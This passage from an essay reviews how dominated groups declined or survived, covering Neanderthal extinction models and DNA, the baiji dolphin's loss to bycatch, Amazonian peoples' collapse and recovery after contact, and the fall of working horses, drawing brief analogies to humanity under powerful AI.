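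Inbreeding turned out to matter less than many people had supposed. It raises the chance that a child inherits the same harmful gene from both parents, but at the levels of harm seen in modern humans, it threatened only populations that started with 50 members. Even if the Neanderthals had consisted of a hundred isolated bands of that size, each band would have had roughly a one in ten chance of extinction, and the species would have disappeared only if every band died out.

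Trouble finding mates was far more dangerous. Ecologists use the term Allee effects for the ways in which thin populations breed or survive less well. Vaesen and colleagues modelled only the effect on breeding:

$$E = p_0\,\frac{N}{N + A}$$

$E$ is the share of women who give birth in a year, $p_0$ is the share who would do so if population size made no difference, $N$ is the size of the population and $A$ is how strongly a small population lowers the birth rate. If $p_0$ is one third, women in a large population have a child every three years on average, and the average gap in a smaller one is $3(1 + A/N)$ years. When the population started at 1,000, every run ended in extinction once $A$ reached 301, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.9 years at the starting size. Gaps among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a population could be heading for extinction without having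 unusually long gaps between births.

At $A = 200$ the gap in the same population is only 3.6 years, but Vaesen and colleagues still saw at least one extinction in ten runs. The formula helps explain why, since the gap reaches 3.9 years when the population falls to about 670. A few bad years could push the population below that size, after which births no longer replace deaths and each loss makes the next more likely. The decline can then continue after the bad years end.

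Chance also endangers small groups. If only five children in an isolated group survive to adulthood, the chance that all of them are the same sex is one in sixteen, while among a hundred children that practically never happens.

A group that competitors or soldiers have reduced to small numbers can therefore die out even without further harm. To save it, someone has to stop the harm early enough or help its numbers recover, for instance by reconnecting it with other groups. The Tasmanian remnant on the Bass Strait islands was tiny but not reproductively isolated, because the women there had children with sealers.

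The evidence that chance alone could have finished the Neanderthals is much stronger than the evidence that it did. Nobody has measured $A$ for Neanderthals or modern humans, so the simulations show only that a modest value would have been enough. The timing is also hard to explain by chance alone. If extinction had been equally likely at any moment in 300,000 years, the chance of it happening in the 5,000 years when modern humans were spreading through Europe would be only about one in sixty. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can persist for a very long time before dying out by chance. They also allow that modern humans may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another, even if the two populations never competed for food.

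This last possibility undermines a purely demographic explanation. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, argue that demography cannot be separated from competition and environment. A woman's chance of finding a partner depends on how far away the next band is, which depends on the climate and on who else lives in the valley.

Very small pressures would have been enough to cause extinction. In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni and colleagues (2019) found that cutting the survival of the youngest children by less than 1.5% ended their simulated population within 2,000 years, and a cut of 0.4% ended it in 10,000. A competitor could do that much damage by making food slightly harder to find. A 10% fall in infant survival, which disease might have caused, wiped out the population much faster than the archaeological record suggests. Violence that cut adult survival by 10% also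 caused sudden extinction, but they doubted that either killing or disease could have reached every group in such a thinly spread population. The threat route and disease are therefore less likely as complete explanations, though they may have destroyed particular bands.

### What the newest DNA evidence changes

In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Most late Neanderthals across Europe belonged to a single branch that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France. Neanderthals had apparently retreated to a smaller area and then spread out again. Their effective population size later fell sharply before they died out.

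*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during roughly the last 12,000 years of the species. The best-preserved genome, from a person who lived about 45,000 years ago, showed none of the long identical stretches that mating between close relatives leaves behind. Harmful mutations also did not build up over time. In *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026), Benjamin Peter, one of the geneticists, says this population "does not seem to be dying out".

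Earlier evidence had pointed to inbreeding. Neanderthals in the Altai mountains of Siberia mated with close relatives, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* linked bone defects in a Spanish group to inbreeding. The Belgian genomes make it hard to argue that inbreeding weakened the whole species. They conflict less with the work of Vaesen and colleagues, who had already found inbreeding too weak to explain the extinction. The genomes also suggest that Neanderthals around the river Meuse, whose basin holds most of the Belgian sites, could find unrelated partners, which is a problem for any account in which every late Neanderthal group was isolated.

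A sudden collapse could still have come afterwards. Each generation, a population loses on average a fraction of its genetic variety equal to one divided by twice its effective size. If that size fell from 3,000 to 300, the population would lose only about 3% of its variety over the next 500 years. A population can therefore shrink by nine-tenths and disappear before its genomes show much damage. The genome of a person who died 45,000 years ago also could not show a crash that came later. Discover Magazine's *Neanderthals in Northwestern Europe Lived in Connected Communities* notes that the findings do not rule out demographic weakness.

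They don't establish competition either. Modern humans were in north-western Europe from about 47,000 years ago, but the dates of bone tools from the Belgian sites suggest that the two populations did not overlap in that region. If the Meuse Neanderthals had gone before modern humans arrived, the two did not compete for food there. Competition is the most plausible explanation for the disappearance of the species as a whole, mainly because of the timing, but it has not been shown to be the cause in every region.

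### Absorption

A population can also disappear by interbreeding with a larger one. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated that small numbers of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal groups could have replaced almost all of the Neanderthals' genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither population had any advantage. As a simple illustration, if newcomers supply 1% of the genes in every generation, the original population's share halves in about 69 generations and falls below 2% after 400, or roughly 10,000 years.

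If interbreeding had diluted Neanderthal groups from within, late Neanderthals should have carried plenty of modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count sixteen Neanderthals from the species' last 10,000 years with usable nuclear DNA, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all thirteen modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had Neanderthal ancestors only four to ten generations back. This is strong evidence against such dilution, at least where these sixteen Neanderthals lived.

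Neanderthals may still have been absorbed into modern human groups. Children of mixed couples may have grown up mainly among modern humans, which would explain why their DNA appears only there. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer this as one of several explanations. Others include preferences about partners and poorer survival of mixed children in one of the two populations. If Neanderthal women or their children regularly left to join modern human groups, their original bands would have lost future parents without anyone dying. It is impossible to tell from the DNA whether any who left did so willingly.

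A population absorbed into another disappears as a separate group but still has descendants. People without recent African ancestry get about 1 to 4% of their DNA from Neanderthals, according to BBC Science Focus' *Neanderthals may have died out without help from modern humans*. In the strict sense, Neanderthals therefore did not go extinct, although their distinct anatomy, their way of life and any languages they had are gone. We can't tell from this percentage what happened to most of them. About 2% could remain either from complete absorption into a population fifty times larger or from a few early unions followed by the deaths of all the other Neanderthals.

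The Neanderthals of the Meuse seem more likely to have died without descendants. The Neanderthal DNA in people today is closer to the genome of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to the Belgian one, which suggests that most of the mixing happened elsewhere. Some mixed families also left little trace, as the early modern humans with the most recent Neanderthal ancestors belonged to populations that contributed little DNA to people alive today.

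## The Yangtze river dolphin: extinction that nobody intended

Biologists observed the baiji's decline as it happened, whereas researchers have to infer what happened to the Neanderthals. This pale, long-beaked dolphin lived only in and around the middle and lower Yangtze in China. People on the banks called it the Goddess of the Yangtze and saw it as a symbol of peace and prosperity. It probably died out early this century, and the main cause seems to have been fishing gear set for other animals.

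### From hundreds of dolphins to none

The baiji's range covered about 1,700 kilometres of river, from Yichang to the estuary near Shanghai, along with connected lakes and the neighbouring Qiantang River. The Los Angeles Times' *New Home for Yangtze's 'Goddesses'* puts the population at about 6,000 in the 1950s, which is at best a rough guess. The first estimate based on survey data was about 400, around 1980. Surveys of the whole range between 1997 and 1999 never found more than 13.

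Some 400 million people live in the Yangtze basin. The river is one of China's main shipping routes, and ships struck dolphins. Fishers set rolling hooks, which are long lines of hooks that snag whatever swims into them. Taipei Times (2006) described lines a kilometre long and illegal fishing with explosives and electric current. The Gezhouba Dam cut off the upper end of the dolphins' range in 1981, and the later Three Gorges Dam reduced the small fish they ate and the sandbars they lived around. Factories discharged waste straight into the river.

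In November and December 2006, two boats spent about six weeks searching the main channel throughout the baiji's historical range. Observers watched the surface while the boats towed underwater sound recorders. According to OBIS-SEAMAP, an online database of marine animal surveys, the observers were on watch for 3,100 kilometres on one boat and 3,065 on the other. Each boat therefore covered the river almost twice. The expedition found no baiji, and Turvey, Pitman and colleagues (2007) concluded in *First human-caused extinction of a cetacean species?* that the species was probably extinct.

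The boats could still have missed a few baiji. We can roughly estimate how many from counts of the finless porpoise, a smaller relative that shares the river. Each boat's observers counted a little over 400 porpoises, and the main channel held about 1,100. Allowing for double counting, one boat had perhaps a one in three chance of seeing any particular porpoise. If baiji were as easy to see and were scattered along the river, the chance that one boat would miss them all was $(2/3)^{13}$, or about 0.5%, if thirteen survived, and 44% if two did.

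The second boat and the sound recorders improved these odds. *Estimation of the detection probability for Yangtze finless porpoises* (Akamatsu, Wang and colleagues, 2008) found that the recorders were about twice as likely as the observers to detect a porpoise, mainly because observers overlooked lone animals. The expedition's scientists thought they might have missed one or two baiji. They called the species "functionally extinct", meaning any survivors were too few for it to recover.

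Later evidence also suggests that the baiji is probably extinct. The last verified records are of a pregnant female that stranded in November 2001 and an animal photographed in May 2002. In 2008, Turvey, Barrett and colleagues interviewed 599 people in fishing communities along the river for *Spatial and temporal extinction dynamics in a freshwater cetacean* (2010). About 60% had seen a baiji, but on average their last sighting was in the mid-1980s. Only 33 of the 406 last sightings in the study dated from 2000 or later, and almost half of those were from 2000 and 2001. The species' official status is still "critically endangered, possibly extinct", because nobody can search every part of a large, muddy river at once.

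### Accidental deaths have no natural limit

Turvey, Pitman and colleagues give most weight to bycatch, the accidental capture of animals in fishing gear. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Yangtze River Dolphin (Baiji)* also gives most weight to bycatch, especially on rolling hooks. Pollution is a weaker explanation. A member of the expedition describes the river as highly polluted but not toxic in the Los Angeles Times' *Yangtze dolphin extinct, experts say*, and about 1,800 porpoises still lived in the river and its lakes in 2006. Inbreeding probably wasn't the cause, since *Considerable MHC Diversity Suggests That the Functional Extinction of Baiji Is Not Related to Population Genetic Collapse* found plenty of variety in the baiji's immune-system genes.

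The deaths on hooks were clearly side effects of fishing. The baiji was harmless, and the fishers would have set the same lines even if it had eaten nothing that people wanted. But it did eat fish, so it also lost food to competitors. Samuel Turvey, the zoologist who led both studies, told the BBC that stocks of some of its prey had fallen to a thousandth of their pre-industrial level (Black 2006, *Last chance for China's dolphin*). He also mentioned a factory that made bags from dolphin skin during the Great Leap Forward, China's industrial drive of 1958 to 1962. So some people did profit from killing baiji, though there seems to have been no demand for dead ones during the final decline.

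Barbara Taylor, a biologist who took part in the 2006 search, says in Live Science's *Dolphin Species Goes Extinct Due to Humans* that uncontrolled whaling did not drive any whale species to extinction. By contrast, she calls accidental deaths that few people see "much more insidious".

A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose a day's hunting costs $c$, each animal sells for $p$, and a day's hunting catches a share $q$ of a population of $N$ animals. The hunter earns $pqN$ and makes a profit only while

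$$N > \frac{c}{pq}$$

Below that number, hunters lose money and have reason to stop, which may leave enough animals for the population to recover. This protection fails if the price rises as the animal gets rarer, or if hunters kill the last ones while hunting something else. People hunted Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, to extinction by 1768.

A fisher with rolling hooks earns his living from other species, so he has no reason to stop when dolphins become rare. If $r$ is the rate at which the dolphins would increase without fishing and $h$ is the rate at which the gear kills them, then a population that starts at $N_0$ changes over time $t$ as

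$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(r-h)t}$$

If $h$ is larger than $r$, the population keeps shrinking until the last few die by chance. Biologists usually assume that a dolphin population can grow by at most about 4% a year. For 400 baiji that is sixteen animals, so more than sixteen accidental deaths a year would have started a decline.

A fall from 400 dolphins to 13 in eighteen years is a decline of about 17% a year. Fishing gear would have had to kill more than a fifth of the population every year to cause that alone. It may have done so, but the 13 were only the animals that surveyors saw, and hunger and ship strikes probably contributed. There is good evidence that bycatch was the largest cause, but not that it would have been enough on its own.

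### Why concern did not save it

Many people wanted the baiji to survive. China passed laws to protect it from the late 1970s and banned harmful fishing methods, and officials created reserves along the river from the late 1980s. But the authorities could rarely enforce the rules on such a busy river, and the reserves did not suit the animal. By 2000 conservationists believed that baiji lived mainly in three stretches totalling 285 kilometres, about a sixth of the main channel. But people interviewed in 2008 reported sightings from 1997 or later in every 100-kilometre section. Individual baiji could travel more than 200 kilometres, so they could leave a reserve and be caught on fishing hooks outside it.

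The alternative was to move the dolphins to a safer place. In 1992 officials set aside Tian'e-Zhou, a 21-kilometre lake that had once been a bend of the Yangtze. *Integrated Conservation Strategy for Endangered Small Cetaceans* (Hao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists moved one female there in 1995. She died within a year, mainly because the lake lacked proper facilities, and no other baiji was moved there. Specialists disagreed for years about whether to concentrate on protecting the dolphins in the river or moving them to the lake.

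Moving the animals would have been cheap. A plan from about 2002 would have paid fifty fishermen to round up every remaining baiji, at a total cost of $6 million, or 1.5 US cents per resident of the Yangtze basin. A later plan put the first year's costs at £200,000 to £300,000. Beijing Review (2007) reported that the reserve cost at least 100,000 yuan (then about $13,000) a year to run, and that its manager called the funding situation awkward. It also reported that nobody had surveyed the baiji in the six years before the 2006 expedition.

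Although a rescue would have been inexpensive, it might still have failed. By 2002 the dolphins were very hard to find, and some experts feared that a small captive group would become inbred. A male named Qi Qi lived in captivity for over twenty years, but the other captured baiji soon died. A rescue probably had its best chance in the 1980s, when hundreds of baiji remained and there was still time to learn from mistakes. The international plan that Turvey helped write came out in 2006 and still needed funding that June, four years after the last verified sighting.

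One reason for the delay is that the concern was spread across many people. Five cents from every resident of the basin would have paid for the $6 million plan three times over. But nobody was collecting the money, and anyone who cared could hope that somebody else would pay, which economists call a free-rider problem.

Responsibility for the deaths was spread even more thinly. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 20,000 boats fished the river. A population of 400 baiji could replace sixteen accidental deaths a year, so the average crew could kill no more than one dolphin every 1,250 years without the population shrinking. Almost every crew could truthfully say it had never killed a baiji, even while the fleet as a whole was wiping them out. A fisher who gave up his hooks would have immediately lost part of his catch, and the dolphins would have died anyway unless most of the others did the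 same.

The people who cared most about the baiji had little control over the river. Biologists at the Institute of Hydrobiology in Wuhan studied the dolphin and drew up rescue plans, but they could not give orders to fishing fleets, shipping companies or dam builders. The central government could, and it had already declared the animal protected, but for decades it gave the river's economic development a much higher priority. Slight concern, which some writers think would be enough for a powerful AI to spare humanity, did not save the baiji, even though a rescue attempt would have cost very little. Saving it required stronger and earlier concern among people who could change how the river was used.

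### The porpoise that recovered

The finless porpoise faced the same hooks and ships, and for a time it seemed likely to die out like the baiji. Estimates of its population in the early 1990s range from about 2,700 to 3,600, and by 2017 only 1,012 were left. This time the government intervened, starting a programme to protect the Yangtze in 2016 and a ten-year fishing ban in 2021. It also restricted sand dredging and made chemical plants move or modernise. Hao and colleagues say the loss of the baiji helped bring about this change of policy.

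The porpoise population rose to 1,249 in 2022 and 1,426 in 2025, according to ECNS's *Fishing ban revives Yangtze finless porpoises* (2026). It grew about 4.5% a year between those years, close to the fastest biologists would expect, so accidental deaths have probably become rare. But counts of river porpoises are imprecise, and the population is still only about half as large as in the early 1990s.

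This recovery cost much more than the baiji plans, because making the river safer meant the fishing industry had to give up ten years of catches across the basin, while the baiji plans only involved saving a few dolphins in a lake. The porpoises benefited from both approaches. Scientists had put some in Tian'e-Zhou in 1990 to test whether the lake would suit baiji, and three such lakes now hold more than 150 porpoises as insurance against another collapse in the river.

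### The main causes of species loss

Side effects are not the largest cause of wildlife decline worldwide. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, ranked changes in land and sea use as the largest direct cause, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry et al., 2022) kept the same top two but ranked pollution third.

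The top two causes are mostly competition, since people take the animals' habitat or their bodies. Pollution, climate change and invasive species are side effects. Neither ranking has a separate category for animals that people kill because they seem dangerous, such as wolves and snakes. The categories also hide some accidental deaths, because bycatch usually counts as fishing and therefore as exploitation. The Chinese paddlefish, a giant fish from the same river as the baiji, faced a more even mix of competition and side effects. People caught it for food, and dams built for other purposes cut it off from its spawning grounds.

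These rankings cover all damage to nature, including shrinking populations and habitats as well as extinctions. Side effects play a larger part in extinctions. In a 2023 assessment, IPBES found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions of plants and animals and were the only cause of 16%. Most of these extinctions happened on islands, where a species may have a single small population, no experience of the new predator or disease, and nowhere else to go.

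## Peoples of lowland South America: collapse from disease, and recovery

An unfamiliar disease can be as dangerous to an isolated human population as to an island species. After Europeans reached South America around 1500, epidemics killed much of the population of the lowlands, the forests and plains east of the Andes. Yet more than two hundred Indigenous peoples still live in Brazil alone, and most are now growing fast. Because so many separate societies went through a similar collapse, researchers can at least try to estimate how often a dominated group survives.

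The reference series Country Studies puts Brazil's Indigenous population at 2 to 5 million in the early sixteenth century and about 150,000 by the early twentieth, a fall of 92 to 97%. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives*, which also covers Mexico, provides a rough check from DNA. It estimates that effective population sizes fell by about 90% on average over the last twenty generations, with falls of 99% for the Tupi and 83% for the Jê, two of Brazil's large language families.

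### Why everyone falls ill at once

Measles can persist only where there are always new people to infect. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett showed that it was always present in cities of more than about 250,000 people, but that in smaller places it repeatedly died out and returned only when somebody brought it back. Many Amazonian societies have only a few hundred members. An outbreak there infects nearly everyone and then ends. If measles returns fifty years later, most of the people who became immune will have died, and the population will be almost as vulnerable as before.

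When measles reaches a village without immunity, the hunters, the gardeners and the mothers of small children all fall ill in the same few weeks, so nobody can bring food or water. Patients who would have survived with ordinary nursing die of hunger, thirst or pneumonia. This is less likely in a city, where most adults had measles as children and can nurse the sick. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) quotes a woman of the Matis, a Brazilian people whom outsiders contacted in the 1970s, on her family's deaths: "We were too weak to bury them."

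Some researchers think Indigenous Americans also inherited weaker defences against these infections. But death rates have fallen within a few decades, far too quickly for genes to have changed much, so acquired immunity and better care must explain much of the fall.

These deaths pass both tests for a side effect. A trader with influenza infects people whether or not they are dangerous, and whether or not they own anything he wants. Missionaries did seek out the people themselves, but to convert them, and the deaths defeated that purpose. Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados* reports that a quarter of the Zo'é of northern Brazil died of ordinary illnesses after missionaries approached them in the 1980s, and that so many died that the missionaries asked Funai, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, for help. The mission disputes the magazine's account.

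Infections can also pass from neighbour to neighbour and reach people who have never met an outsider. Early epidemics may have travelled far this way, but most documented outbreaks of the past 150 years stayed within one society.

### Losses and recovery

Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected accounts of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the epidemics. In the median epidemic, 32 people out of 180 died within a year, or 18%. The mean death rate was 25% and the highest was 97%.

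Epidemics killed fewer people as time passed after a society's first sustained peaceful contact with outsiders:

$$m = 0.26\,e^{-0.036t}$$

Here $m$ is the share of the population that an epidemic kills in a year and $t$ is the number of years since contact. The curve gives a death rate of 26% at contact, 13% after twenty years and 4% after fifty. It fits loosely, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation in death rates between epidemics. Epidemics came about seven years apart on average. Three epidemics striking one, eight and fifteen years after contact, with the death rates on the curve, would together kill about half of a population that had no births in the meantime.

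Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, found losses of a similar size in census records. They studied 238 contacted societies in Brazil, but only 24 populations had a census at contact and another within twenty years. Those 24 shrank by 43% on average.

Most of the collapse had happened before peaceful contact. For 22 populations, earlier estimates were also available, from an average of 45 years before contact, and they were 5.5 times as large as the numbers at contact. A people that shrank by that factor and then lost another 43% would be left with about a tenth of its earlier size. Raids, flight and loss of land, as well as disease, could have contributed to the decline before contact. Some peoples shrank that much within a few years. According to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, the Nambikwara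 lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956.

Surviving societies usually recovered quickly. Populations reached their lowest point 8.6 years after contact on average, and about 85% of the surviving societies have grown since, most of them by 3 to 4% a year. At 4%, a population doubles in about eighteen years and recovers from a 90% loss in about sixty. Epidemics tend to kill infants and old people, so a large share of the survivors are of childbearing age. Some of the growth came from remnants of other peoples joining the societies in the sample, rather than from births.

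Hamilton and colleagues also simulated the century after contact. Groups of two people died out in 98% of runs, while groups of more than 500 almost never did. Several real societies have recovered from fewer than ten people, although others of that size seem close to disappearing.

### Killing and land seizure

Indigenous groups in the region also died from deliberate killing. Survival International's *Uncontacted Peoples* describes how Funai's agents reached the Akuntsu of western Brazil in 1995 and found that cattle ranchers had taken their land and then massacred almost all of them. The ranchers had then bulldozed the houses to hide the evidence. Competition for land led to the killing, as it did in Tasmania, and disease played little part in the Akuntsu's collapse.

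Barsanetti and Ferreira (2024), in *Historical Occupation and Modern Deforestation*, tried to sort extinctions by cause. They used a map that the ethnographer Curt Nimuendajú completed in 1944, which has 599 entries for groups recorded in the Brazilian Amazon after 1800. He marked 130 of them as extinct. Using Nimuendajú's sources, they linked 43 of these to assimilation, 37 to violence and 14 to disease, with some groups in more than one category. They could not identify a cause for at least 36.

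Most researchers think disease was the main cause of the population's collapse, yet these sources mention violence in more than twice as many extinctions as disease. Violence may in fact have been more likely to wipe out a whole group, because an epidemic usually leaves some immune survivors, whereas raiders can come back for any survivors. But an epidemic far from any European would have left no written record, and the perpetrators of massacres had reason to keep quiet. Barsanetti and Ferreira think the sources under-report both causes, so the ratio between them is not reliable.

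Coercion also made disease worse. In the late eighteenth century the Portuguese forced people from different groups into settlements under military control in what is now Roraima, in far northern Brazil. *Afro-Indigenous Cosmographies of Mobility* describes the epidemics that followed. Deaths in such places, like those of the Tasmanians at Wybalenna, had both a deliberate cause, the forced settlement, and an accidental one, the disease.

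Disease in turn made land easier to take. Barsanetti and Ferreira found that each extinct group within 20 kilometres of a place was associated with about 26% more deforestation there than the regional average by 2010. The link held for extinctions through disease or violence but not through assimilation, where people often stayed on the land under a new identity. They conclude that the presence of Indigenous people had deterred settlers. An unplanned epidemic could therefore help ranchers several generations later.

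### What made recovery possible

Survivors had some immunity, but their children were protected only if they caught the same infections or were vaccinated. Medical care could save people in the first outbreak. Kim Hill, an anthropologist who worked on the epidemic study, was present soon after several first contacts. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Ache in Paraguay, and only one person died. Missionaries cared for the Yora of Peru for up to six months after contact, then went on leave, and dozens of Yora died within weeks.

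Even a well-equipped team could fail to prevent deaths. Sydney Possuelo, who later ran Funai's department for isolated peoples, took doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter to meet the Arara in 1981, but he recalls in Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) that people still died. These few recollections are not a controlled comparison, but the Yora case suggests that care has to continue for years.

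Conditions improved over the century. The statistical model in the epidemic study predicts 24% mortality for an epidemic at contact in 1963 and 10% for one in 2015. The four recorded epidemics since 2000 each killed less than 5%, although two were hepatitis, probably of a type that is rarely fatal.

Brazil's government meant to protect Indigenous peoples long before it did so effectively. In 1910 it founded an Indian Protection Service under Cândido Rondon, an army officer who told his men to die if necessary but never to kill an Indian. *Indians in Brazil* reports that the anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro counted 87 peoples that became extinct between 1900 and 1957, more than a third of the total. Rondon's rule could not control rubber tappers and ranchers or stop measles, which had no vaccine until 1963. A government inquiry in 1967 exposed atrocities against Indigenous people, and a new agency,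 Funai, replaced the service. Reports of those atrocities led campaigners in Britain to found Survival International in 1969.

Brazil's Indigenous population began to recover before the 1988 constitution led to a wave of new reserves. *Indigenous Demographics* gives Ribeiro's estimate of 99,700 Indigenous people in Brazil in 1957 and a figure of 228,000 for 1986, which implies growth of almost 3% a year. The 1957 estimate was probably too low, but the censuses of individual societies also show early growth. By 2022, protected Indigenous lands covered 23% of the Brazilian Amazon. Land rights matter more once a recovery has begun, because a growing population needs somewhere to hunt and plant.

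Those rights depend on people who will enforce them. In Tasmania the governor issued orders for restraint that nobody enforced. Brazil has had Funai staff, prosecutors, doctors and campaigners who could work inside the dominant society, and Indigenous organisations that could put pressure on that society. Enforcement is still patchy. In the Araribóia territory in north-eastern Brazil, Guajajara people patrol the forest themselves to keep loggers away from their isolated Awá neighbours. Discover Magazine's *Historic Contact With an Isolated Tribe in the Brazilian Amazon* (2026) reports that attackers have killed many Guajajara.

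### Peoples who still avoid contact

Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. These people know that outsiders exist and avoid them. Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, lists 114 records of such groups in the Brazilian Amazon but has confirmed only 29. Its policy since 1987 has been to leave them alone. Internazionale's *Sulle tracce dei popoli isolati* (2026) describes how Funai staff visit winter camps in summer, when nobody is there, and estimate a group's size from the marks that hammock ropes leave on trees.

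Survival International warns that almost half of the groups could disappear within ten years if nobody stops the loggers, miners and ranchers who threaten them. That would be about 6% a year, compared with less than 1% a year in Ribeiro's count for 1900 to 1957. A higher rate is possible because today's groups are often tiny, but Survival International is a campaigning organisation, and it is warning about what could happen rather than forecasting what will. Daniel Aristizabal, who heads the secretariat of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he didn't have enough information to endorse the claim.

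In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to measure forest clearings made by eight isolated groups, and found only one group that was large and clearly growing. They recommended that governments contact the small, stagnant groups if medical teams could stay for a long time. They argued partly from the steep decline in population before peaceful contact, since people who avoid officials may still meet armed loggers. Possuelo and Survival International reply that contact has repeatedly killed people even when it was carefully planned.

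The largest group, in the Brazilian state of Acre, has continued to expand. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* that it has 500 to 1,000 people. They see its expansion as tentative support for leaving such groups alone. The group's cleared area has been growing by 17% a year, much faster than a population can grow through births, so steel tools probably explain part of the increase. Most other groups remain small and cut off from one another.

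I think both sides are partly right. For a group of forty people surrounded by miners, well-run contact would probably be safer than slow decline, but governments have rarely paid for years of care in remote forest. Some groups may also run out of time to choose whether to make contact. In November 2026, about twenty isolated Awá approached a government team and asked for food, according to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026). Campaigners suspect that intruders had left the group short of food.

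### The societies missing from the record

All 238 societies in the census study survived long enough for somebody to count them. A people that an epidemic destroyed in 1650 can't appear in the sample, so the fact that 85% of these societies are growing doesn't tell us how many survived in the first place. Estimates of how many vanished differ widely:

| Source of estimate | Share that disappeared | Period |
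|---|---|---|
| Hamilton and colleagues | About 75% of known societies | Since the sixteenth century |
| Ribeiro's count | More than a third | 1900 to 1957 |
| Nimuendajú's map, from Barsanetti and Ferreira | 22% of entries | Recorded after 1800, extinct by 1944 |

If three-quarters of societies disappeared and 85% of the rest are growing, only about 21% of the original societies survived and recovered. The 75% is a rough figure because it leaves out peoples who vanished before anyone recorded their names.

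The same bias affects other results. The median low point among the surviving societies was 108 people, which Hamilton and colleagues treat as a guide to the smallest viable population. Judging whether 108 is enough also requires knowing how many groups fell to that size and then died out. Their simulation doesn't fully solve this, since its death rates after contact come from societies that survived. Also, when the last families of one people join another, the first society goes extinct and its members add to the second's growth.

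Nimuendajú, however, called a people extinct when it no longer existed as a distinct community, even if its members had joined another. By 1822, assimilated descendants of Indigenous people were the largest ethnic group in the Brazilian Amazon. These estimates must therefore overstate how many peoples became extinct in the strict sense, leaving no descendants, though nobody can say by how much.

The evidence supports some limited conclusions. Dominated peoples often survived losing 80 or 90% of their members, and those with several hundred people left had good prospects once the epidemics and attacks eased. Before modern medicine and enforceable land rights, a large minority, and perhaps most, of Brazil's peoples ceased to exist as separate societies.

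We can't derive a single survival rate from this, let alone one for humanity under AI. Most of the 238 societies faced the same diseases and the same government, so their outcomes were not independent. If Brazil had abandoned vaccination and its reserves in the 1970s, the prospects of nearly all of them would have worsened together.

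## Working horses after the engine, and whether being useful protects a weaker group

A stronger party may also keep a weaker group alive because it profits from the group's work. People bred and fed millions of horses to pull ploughs and wagons, then bred far fewer once engines did the work for less. Nate Soares uses the horses as a warning about AI, but some economists think people would fare better than horses did because people can trade, move away or refuse to produce.

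### From 26.7 million to fewer than 3 million

The number of horses and mules on American farms reached 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode (2001) in *Reshaping the Landscape*. City horses declined sooner, and the number of horses living off farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The decline on farms accelerated, with a fall of 44% in the twenty years to 1940, 46% in the next ten and more than 57% in the eight after that, according to Csorba (1959) in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*.

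The United States has more horses now than in 1960. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* of 2023 puts the total at 6.65 million. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted only 2.4 million horses and ponies, plus about 258,000 mules, burros and donkeys, but it covers only farms and so leaves out most riding stables.

In the early twentieth century, a grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres (1.2 hectares) of cropland a year. American horses and mules used 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, and those on farms grazed another 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres of cropland. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and gave most of the pasture to cattle.

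Tractors replaced horses one task at a time. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. A model that could weed went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres made tractors better at hauling from 1932. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for anything. Csorba cites a study from the American South in which tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules.

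Horses stayed competitive with tractors for a while because they became cheaper. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915, after inflation. Feed prices also fell, partly because tractors had freed so much land to grow crops. A farmer who already owned a healthy horse therefore had some reason to keep using it. This is why many historians who compared horses with tractors found little difference in cost.

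Breeders could not wait for the old horses to wear out, because they had to recover the cost of raising a colt for three years. Olmstead and Rhode measured their incentive with a ratio that they were tempted to call "Dobbin's q", a pun on an economist's measure for investment called Tobin's q:

$$q = \frac{\text{price of a grown horse}}{\text{cost of raising one}}$$

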